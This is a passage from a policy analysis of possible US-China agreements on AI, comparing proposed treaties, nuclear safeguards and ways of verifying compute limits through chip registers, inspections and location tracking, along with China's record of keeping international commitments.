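China would still have to give up something valuable. AI runs on ordinary devices and billions of people use it, so Emery‑Xu and his co-authors see a case for letting users reach advanced models only through an online interface, without being able to copy them. China would then have to stop publishing the weights of its most dangerous models. Many Chinese companies win users abroad by publishing weights, so Beijing would want compensation, most obviously advanced chips. China accepted a comparable exchange in 1997, when it gave up nuclear cooperation with Iran in return for access to American reactors.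 Its compliance later came into doubt, but a published model would be much easier to notice than a secret shipment of centrifuge parts.

The most demanding design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later.

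The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

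A limit on compute alone would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of calculations. The draft assumes that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could therefore achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute on the day of signing. For this reason, the treaty also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, and governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

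The plan from Scher and his co-authors combines arms control between Washington and Beijing with non-proliferation towards everyone else. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. So they agree with Ellwood that the rules must eventually cover every country, but they would have the two governments start, then bring in the rest through benefits, sanctions and, if necessary, other means of disrupting AI projects.

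The treaty would give up the American technological lead, as Scher and his co-authors admit, and that is a large part of its appeal for China. In return, China would have to let inspectors into its data centres, restrict its own researchers and forgo whatever stronger AI might have done for its economy and army. Scher and his co-authors judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that let rivals see more of what each other is doing.

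*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some of the limits into the chips. The hardware could block training beyond a set amount or stop working without a current licence. But American companies design most of the best chips, so Beijing would have good reason to fear that Washington could switch off the ones in China. China would accept such a scheme only if it also had some control over the licences.

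| Design | What members give up | What they receive | Who decides | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agency | Freedom from inspection above a threshold | Assurance about other projects | An international authority | Not specified |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Unmonitored frontier training; chip exports to uncertified countries | Advanced chips and shared benefits | The agency and the chip producers | Probably outside, with a route to chips |
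| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Frontier AI below common safety standards; risky exports to non-members | Frontier hardware and software, and aid for poorer members | Members, with the United States and its allies at the core | Open, and perhaps essential if its chips improve |
| Emery‑Xu and colleagues' NPT+ | Leading powers: spreading the technology and some uses of it. Others: acquiring it | Fewer new rivals and clearer norms | The states that enforce it | Privileged if it counts as a leading power |
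| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, some research and private control of large chip clusters | Assurance that rivals have stopped, and access to permitted AI | A council that starts with the United States and China | Joint leader |

In these designs, China's status tends to be higher the more restraint the leading powers must accept. A coalition can deny China chips without its consent, but nobody can make China stop training its own models unless it agrees. An offer of equal status is therefore likely to come with heavy obligations, and Beijing may prefer a lower status with fewer obligations.

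An agreement could also offer China safety technology. Hatz summarises a 2024 study in which Jeffrey Ding examined how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety techniques with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex techniques were harder to share, because engineers had to work closely together and each side risked revealing secrets. A written standard for testing AI models would therefore be easier to give China than help with securing the computers that store the models' weights.

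### What China says it wants

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the British summit. It states that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back and "technological monopolies" that disrupt the supply chain. It calls for a greater voice for developing countries and for open-source AI technology. It also supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, so China's stated position has included at least some openness to an AI agency.

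In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, went further, presenting a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization with provisional headquarters in the city. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he named the shortage of chips as an obstacle. That November, Xi promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea as a way to make AI a public good.

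NIPP, an American defence think tank, presents Li's proposals as a response to a change of policy in Washington. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Three months later, the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect. Belfield and O'Keefe had written their proposals the year before, when Washington seemed a likely founder of an AI agency, but by mid-2025 the proposal for a new organisation was coming from Beijing.

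China's organisation would offer poorer countries membership, training and technology, and give China influence as the host. But neither the initiative nor the action plan caps model training or requires developers to keep dangerous weights private, so the risks of published weights and permissive models would remain much the same. Like the American coalition's proposals, Beijing's would burden their sponsor less than its rival.

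China's complaint about chips resembles Zhou Enlai's attack on the test ban in 1963. Zhou argued that the leading countries had written rules that barely restricted them and kept others behind. Both complaints were partly true, and both suited a country trying to catch up. China eventually dropped its objection to unequal nuclear rules and joined the NPT in 1992 as a privileged member, although the treaty was as unequal as it had been in 1968.

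A deal that made China a recognised AI power would again test the principle of equal rights for every country, which is incompatible with an agreement between two countries to restrain the rest. The nuclear precedent suggests that Beijing would accept the inequality if it benefited, but that it could take a long time to do so. China may also have more to lose now. In the 1960s it had little to sell to the countries whose rights it defended, whereas today they are customers for its open-weight models.

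In November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres made a proposal that resembles China's in form but would require more. He wanted governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, beginning with safety measures, testing and basic oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council that the framework should rest on two UN bodies: a dialogue in which every country has a voice and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also called for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of verifying risks, and "credible and independent oversight".

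Guterres mentioned nuclear energy alongside aviation and medicine as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account. Applying this approach to AI would be closer to reactor safety rules than to the NPT, and it would create no privileged class of states. China would get the equality it has asked for since 2023, so its response to independent oversight would show how much of its objection is to inequality and how much is to outside checks.

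### Whether rivals must first feel vulnerable

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND think the difficulty is more basic than the terms on offer. As Hatz summarises their 2025 study, the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union had become vulnerable to each other and found that they both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The Baruch Plan came too early, when only the United States had the bomb. Boudreaux and his colleagues consider an agreement like the NPT unlikely for AI until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see a benefit in joint restraint.

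In nuclear strategy, stability has a fairly clear meaning, which is that neither side can gain by striking first because the other could still retaliate. For AI, it could mean that neither country gains by rushing ahead or by attacking the other's data centres, but governments have not agreed on a definition. Participants at a meeting described by FAS (2026) thought that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons to use the same framework for strategic stability and needs a new one.

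The timing of the NPT supports Boudreaux's argument, but other parts of the nuclear regime fit it less well. The Soviet Union helped draft the IAEA's statute in 1956, when it was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons. France joined the export group in the 1970s while rejecting the NPT. Mutual vulnerability may therefore be necessary for a bargain in which rivals give up important options, but not for an agency with modest powers or common rules on exports. MIRI's treaty depends on mutual vulnerability much more than Guterres's framework does.

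Nuclear weapons also affect how much either country has to fear from losing an AI race. James Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that artificial general intelligence will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the country that comes second will still be able to deter an attack, so neither has to put winning above everything else, and both can accept some restraint. If Washington or Beijing believes instead that a lead of a few months could let one country disarm the other, it will see any pause as a risk to its survival.

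If Fearon is right, each government has less to fear from its rival's AI, which removes one obstacle to an agreement but also one motive for it. The remaining motive is the danger he emphasises, that small groups will get weapons of mass destruction. Washington and Moscow had a similar motive for negotiating the NPT, and this one would favour a design like NPT+. But fear of small groups does not give the two governments a reason to halt their own training. They would have one only if they feared losing control of their own systems.

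### The missing shared shock

Writers on the nuclear analogy often point out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, but Hiroshima did not produce an agreement. Hatz describes the years after it as a rare period when leaders took radical proposals seriously, yet the Baruch Plan failed during those years. The Cuban missile crisis led to a test ban in under a year. It had put both governments in danger at the same time, and each could see that the other was frightened too.

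Employees left major AI developers in September 2026 out of concern about the technology, according to Lrytas. Responding to such concerns from people who work on AI, Guterres said that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). But the two most important governments did not draw the same conclusion. One of Guterres's warnings came after Trump had played down the danger, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*.

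Worried officials tended to focus on the other country's models. American congressional committees warned about GLM-5.3, while China's minister of state security named Claude and GPT. The attacks on South Korean financial firms that autumn could have alarmed both governments, because the attacker used Chinese and American models together. But the attacks exposed records and killed no one, and the victims were in a third country.

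Belfield argues that systematic testing can give governments the evidence they need to agree about the dangers of AI, without a disaster to persuade them. He is answering critics of an IAEA for AI, who say that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. By late 2026 testing had produced a good deal of this evidence, including the results of the British and American tests of Kimi K3. But a government is less likely to trust a finding about its own companies if it comes from a rival's institute. If Chinese and Western institutes jointly tested models from both sides, the results would be harder for either side to dismiss.

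Waiting for a shock is also riskier with AI than it was with the bomb. The Cuban crisis ended without a nuclear exchange, and both sides could still negotiate over weapons they controlled. Scher and his co-authors argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous AI system, because afterwards they would have to control who runs such systems as well as who trains them. If the first event frightening enough to persuade Washington and Beijing involved a model with published weights, their agreement would come too late to contain that model.

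## What an AI agreement could count and inspect

Even if the United States and China feared the same thing, each would want a way to check on the other before it limited its own AI development. The IAEA has monitored nuclear material for more than sixty years, and many proposals for an AI agency borrow its methods, which detect some kinds of cheating much better than others.

### How nuclear safeguards work

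A country under safeguards first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, so inspectors know where material should enter, be stored and leave.

Next comes accounting. The plant reports what it holds, receives and ships, and the agency works out whether anything is missing:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

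Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 409 kg. One kilogram is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or an instrument may be slightly wrong.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's 2022 glossary, whose definition allows for losses during manufacture. The quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). It is 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

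Accounting can't always detect a loss of that size. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what has moved, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

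Inspectors then visit the plant to compare its books with the material there, weigh and sample some of it, and check the seals. They also wipe surfaces to test for particles of nuclear material, and study satellite images. How often they visit depends on the material. The agency aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year.

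If the inspectors find a serious problem, they report it to the IAEA's board of 35 member states, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The Council can authorise force or order sanctions, which each government then has to carry out.

These checks work best on material that a country has declared. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's covert weapons programme only after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War and faced far more intrusive inspections. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the model for additional protocols, which let inspectors ask about more activities and visit undeclared locations.

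Iran began a secret nuclear effort, the Amad Plan, in the late 1990s. According to Wasil and his co-authors, an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it in 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, the board reported it to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying with it.

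Routine accounting did not reveal the hidden programme in either country. Inspectors were much better at establishing the facts once a war or an informer had shown them where to look. An AI agreement would probably also depend on outside tips.

### What could take the place of uranium

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to working. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published research, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret.

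A chip register would serve the same purpose as nuclear material accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and the entry is updated with every sale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could produce advanced chips, so a register could start by recording chips as they leave the factory. The regulator would also have to find the chips sold before the register began.

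Declarations of data centres and large training runs have precedents. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. An American executive order of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, set reporting rules for cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. But Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

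Visits to data centres need no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, read their serial numbers and compare both with the register. They can't tell what a running chip is calculating by looking at it. The treaty drafted at MIRI deals with this partly by having inspectors rerun some of the declared work and compare it with the declaration. If that and the other checks aren't enough, Scher and colleagues would have the owner switch the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

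Chips could also report their activity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and an owner could falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach wide enough use.

| Nuclear safeguard | Possible AI counterpart | Maturity according to Ansari |
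|---|---|---|
| Declaration of plants and material | Reports of large clusters and training runs | Usable now, without independent checks |
| Material accounting | Register of chips, owners and locations | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres | Usable now |
| Satellite images and environmental samples | Measurements of power use | Usable now for rough detection |
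| Seals and cameras | Chips that show tampering and sign reports on their work | Needs research before a treaty could rely on it |
| No close equivalent | Chips that count their own operations; proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| No close equivalent | Training runs that start only with several governments' approval | Speculative |

Methods that work today can show that a large data centre exists and roughly how busy it is. Most methods for checking whether a developer has kept to a limit on training are still experimental.

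The protections on the chips would not have to be perfect, though. A government laboratory could probably defeat those on a single chip, but Ansari thinks it implausible that anyone would do this by hand to thousands. A broken seal alerts the IAEA to tampering, and a chip that bore marks of tampering would be useful in the same way. A flaw that the manufacturer had hidden in every chip would be much harder to catch. The United States and China would each worry about such flaws in the other's chips, so both would want to examine the designs.

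### A training run in numbers

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip completes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 32,000 chips.

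About 32,000 chips would be hard to hide. If each one draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes use. Inspectors could look for the power lines, electricity bills, the building's heat and purchase records for the chips. This evidence would reveal a large computing centre, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the centre was training AI, because climate models and other scientific work also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

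Software does better when the operator cooperates. Ansari cites work in which it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Nobody had systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the training.

A developer could also cheat by training more slowly, since the same training needs only about 8,000 chips if it is spread over a year. It could divide the chips among many sites, too. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. One of these runs exchanged data only every 38 minutes, which left little traffic to notice. These models were small, however, and it was unclear whether the technique could keep up with the most advanced models.

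The example also shows why the MIRI draft would limit people to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the same 40%, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. To complete the larger run in 90 days, someone cheating would have to connect 2,000 clusters of 16 chips.

Better algorithms make hiding easier every year. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the same model becomes much cheaper to train:

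| Time since signing | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

By the third year the run would fall below the EU's threshold, and a site with 1,200 chips would be easy to mistake for an ordinary business data centre. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips needed. The significant quantity of plutonium does not shrink like this, because physics limits how little material can sustain a nuclear explosion.

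Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly lower the limit. The panel would have grounds to do so whenever a model matched an older model's test results with less compute. The limit would also include a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But each reduction brings more companies under inspection, including some that will have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

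Inspectors who counted only the compute used in the first big training run would also miss three ways to make models more capable. A developer can give a finished model more computing time to work on each question, use a large model to teach a smaller one, or improve an existing model with further training that usually takes less than 1% of the original compute.

### How well chips can be tracked

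The best evidence on tracking comes from American export controls, and so far it is discouraging. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If they were all as fast as the chips in the example, they could carry out 14 such training runs at once. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to work from known cases.

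Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who studied methods of tracking chips with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked at in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to report its location. To be useful, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and "ping-based" checks met all four criteria.

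In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to go there and back. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by faking its coded reply from somewhere nearer the server.

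CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results, since an unanswered ping could mean smuggling or just a broken connection.

People in the industry disagree about whether pings are practical. According to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s. Sources told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its AI chips. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules proposed in Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could track the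 chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, was still under negotiation in November as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would allow "periodic" audits as one of several options. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move the chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but arms control negotiators took the same problem seriously. The first START treaty between Washington and Moscow included short-notice inspections.

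American law can require tracking only on chips that American companies design or sell, so it would not cover the growing number of Chinese-made chips. The Chinese government would also have little reason to trust replies from servers that the US government controlled. Even where tracking works, it doesn't show what a chip is being used for.

On the other hand, the smuggling figures reflect export controls that China opposes. Chinese buyers evade the controls because they can't get the chips legally, and their government doesn't want to help American inspectors. If an agreement let China buy chips openly in return for registering them, buyers would have less reason to smuggle and Beijing would have more reason to stop smuggling. China might still hide some chips, but its companies' evasion of foreign export controls is weak evidence of how the government would treat an agreement it had accepted.

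### How good inspection has to be

Inspectors never catch everything, so the practical question is how likely they must be to catch a cheat. Let g be what a government gains by cheating successfully, S the penalty if it is caught, and d the chance of detection. If detection also cancels the gain, the government can expect to receive (1 − d) × g − d × S from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which means that

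d > g / (g + S).

If the penalty for a violation is 30 and the gain from it is 10, inspectors need more than a 25% chance of detecting the violation to deter it. If the gain is 100, they need 77%. A technology that governments believe is decisive therefore requires much better inspection than one that is merely useful, even if the rules and penalties are the same.

This assumes that inspectors catch the violation in time. A government that has finished training its model will probably keep the model even if it is caught, and the condition then becomes d > g / S. A gain of 10 now requires a 33% chance of detection. A gain of 100 would require 333%, which is impossible, so no inspection could deter the violation unless the penalty were larger. Under an AI agreement, catching a training run halfway through would be much more valuable than catching it a month after it ended.

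Combining several imperfect methods makes detection more likely. If three methods each have a 40% chance of catching a violation, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. That would be just enough for the gain of 100 if detection came early. But failures are often related. A secret data centre with unregistered chips would escape both the register and the routine visits, much as Iraq's hidden work escaped both the accounts and the inspectors. An informer inside the company or a satellite image would help more than another check on declared sites.

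The penalty for cheating is hard to raise when the cheater is a great power. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. This was a mild penalty. Each side mainly risked losing the other's restraint, but both said they would still respect the limits on warheads. Under an AI agreement, China and the United States would face a heavier penalty only if each badly wanted the other to keep holding back.

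### Is the nuclear model wrong for AI?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn rejected the nuclear framework in AI Frontiers, arguing that AI is useful for almost everything, that it has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree.

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Most uses of AI, by contrast, have nothing to do with weapons. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, but a country's physics graduates might too, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

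General-purpose technology is hard to inspect because innocent and dangerous work look alike. Uranium's enrichment level is a clue to its purpose, since power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. But the same AI chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. An agreement can avoid much of this difficulty by setting a high threshold, because hardly any hospital or bank needs 32,000 chips for one training run. This approach becomes less effective as algorithms improve and the threshold has to fall.

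Horowitz and Kahn's argument about ingredients is stronger. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. One company in Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips, and it depends on machines from one company in the Netherlands. But Horowitz and Kahn expect China to catch up eventually, partly because export controls reward anyone who finds a substitute. If freely available models come close enough to the best ones, countries will also have less need for the controlled chips.

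Girish Sastry and his co-authors made the main case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that regulators can detect, withhold and measure compute, which is hard to do with data or algorithms. But as Ansari reports, they concede that compute gets somewhat harder to govern each year as training improves and becomes more decentralised, and they call remote control of chips through built-in hardware "highly speculative". They therefore disagree with Horowitz and Kahn less about where the technology is going than about whether governing compute is worthwhile in the time that remains.

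The contrast with uranium is also less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. They describe nuclear technology as dependent on finite and geographically concentrated raw materials, but many countries have uranium ore. General Groves wrongly expected a shortage of it to hold the Soviet Union back. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium is harder than getting ore and, like making chips, takes specialised factories and a lot of skill. Even that became easier once A. Q. Khan was selling the equipment.

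Control over supply also matters more for an agreement that excludes China than for one that includes it. A coalition that wants to deny China chips has to control where they come from, so a Chinese chip industry would undermine its export controls. An agreement that included China could accommodate that industry if China declared what its factories produced, because inspectors only need to know where the chips are, whoever made them.

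Even one crude bomb can transform a country's strategic position, whereas an AI system's strategic value depends on what it can do. This makes a compute limit harder to justify, since nothing special happens at 10²⁶ operations. But if a forbidden training run would produce a model only slightly better than the legal ones, there is little to gain from cheating, and modest inspections may be enough to deter it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could be different if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. An agreement to limit it would then be the one governments were most tempted to break, and it would need the best inspectors.

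Some critics of nuclear-style inspection would rather use bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which set standards for technologies that many countries already have. China belongs to both, so their objection to inspection is not an argument against including China.

### Copies, companies and speed

Material accounting can detect stolen plutonium because the stock goes down, but it cannot detect stolen model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Vermeer found that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical assets. Ansari notes that the weights of the largest models can run to terabytes, which might make a theft slightly easier to notice. Chip inspections can stop someone from making a dangerous model, but they do little about one that already exists, since running a model takes much less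 compute than training it.

Private companies have secrets that they don't want inspectors to see, especially inspectors from a rival country. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly for this reason. That treaty still has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme went undetected until defectors exposed it.

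The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that companies can tolerate inspection. The organisation that implements it, which governments modelled on the IAEA, sends inspectors to private chemical plants. Cloud companies record for billing much of what an AI inspector would want, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records cover only rented computers, not those a developer owns.

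A 90-day training run could begin and end between two yearly visits. The MIRI draft therefore calls for continuous checks at declared sites, and Scher and his co-authors note that the IAEA increasingly uses surveillance equipment around the clock. The first START treaty went further at some missile factories, where inspectors from the other country stayed at the gate day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Inspectors could watch a data centre in much the same way and count the chips going in and out.

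Introducing new chips would take longer than sending inspectors. Ansari expects the most important hardware methods to take six to eight years or more. Ansari also guesses that the spread of chipmaking and of training across many sites will make it hard to impose such methods on manufacturers by about 2032 in the pessimistic case, or 2036 in the optimistic one. Work that began in 2026 might therefore finish only just in time, or too late.

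Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He compared the two cases and concluded that checking AI development need not be harder than the nuclear problems that governments have already managed, provided that developers still depend on thousands of specialised chips and governments prepare. Governments would first have to develop inspection methods that protect secrets, then set up a partial system that they could quickly extend.

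If algorithms improve as fast as the MIRI draft assumes, a run that takes 32,000 chips at signing would still take more than 1,000 chips three years later, so Baker's condition about chips would hold for some time at that level of capability. Governments have been slower with the preparations, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mainly on visits, power readings and the companies' own declarations. Those might deter a government that had little to gain from breaking a rule, but they are unlikely to be enough for a ban on something that either country thought would decide the contest between them.

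## The case for leaving China out, or bringing it in later

Because inspection methods are so limited, an AI agreement would rely heavily on trust. Opponents of including China think that trust would be misplaced. Some would admit China later, once allied democracies have agreed on rules. Others don't want an agreement at all and would rather keep advanced chips from China and stay ahead.

### Would China keep its word?

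A week before the 2023 summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. According to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything the summit agreed, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". She added that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security".

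Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that a treaty with the same terms for both countries would restrain only the United States. American law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They cited Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record in arms control.

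China's critics can point to its record on international commitments. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. The next year, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the 1984 declaration in which China promised Britain to preserve Hong Kong's way of life no longer had any practical significance.

The Soviet record is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg allow. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of one treaty and ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of another, but it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. Dodge and Hochberg are too generous about the American side. The law holds American companies to an agreement only while the United States stays in it, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting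 that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a better test than nuclear policy of whether China complies with international agreements. It required countries to stop making the gas CFC-11 by 2010. Scientists later noticed that emissions were rising again, and Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced about half of the rise or more to eastern China. Chinese authorities then cracked down on illegal producers, and Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level by 2019.

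In the other case, Xi and President Obama agreed in September 2015 that neither government would steal commercial secrets online. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen steeply, although the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. In late 2018 a senior American official said China was well outside the agreement's terms.

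China's record is better on CFC-11, where outsiders could measure the breach and Beijing gained little from it, than on hacking, where the gains were large and proof was difficult. A secret training run is more like the hacking, while publishing dangerous model weights is more like the CFC-11 breach, since anyone can download the file and test it. Truss's objection is therefore strong against a treaty that limits hidden training but much weaker against a rule about published weights. It is weaker still against the summit, whose goal, a shared statement about the risks, would give China very little to cheat on. China's nuclear record also favours the narrower kind of rule, since specific promises made in return for something worked best.

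### Political control, at home and abroad

Air Street Press, which belongs to a London investment firm, answered Ellwood in 2023. Roberts had said Britain could learn from China's AI regulation, and Air Street replied that the regulation served political control more than safety. It cited Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought the regulation's overriding goal was to make the technology serve the party's agenda. China's rules on generative AI require content to reflect "Socialist Core Values", and they do nothing to stop the authorities from using AI to repress Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

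Air Street also pointed to China's habit of hiding disasters. Officials concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 for months and suppressed doctors' early warnings about Covid-19. This is a more serious problem for an AI agreement than censorship, because a partner that hides accidents leaves everyone else without warning.

Air Street argued that China joins international bodies and then changes them to suit its interests. It said China was still clearly violating the promises to open its markets that it made when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. The US government largely agrees. Its trade representative concluded in 2018 that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on the terms it did.

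James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu were more positive in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), finding that China had responded to almost every completed case against it by opening its market at least somewhat. Both assessments can be right, because the cases concern specific written rules, while the broader complaint is about subsidies and state direction that the rules barely cover. Even specific rulings could take years to have an effect. The WTO ruled against China's restrictions on foreign card companies in 2012, but Mastercard did not get approval to process domestic payments until 2023. The United States has also damaged the system by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it could no longer hear cases.

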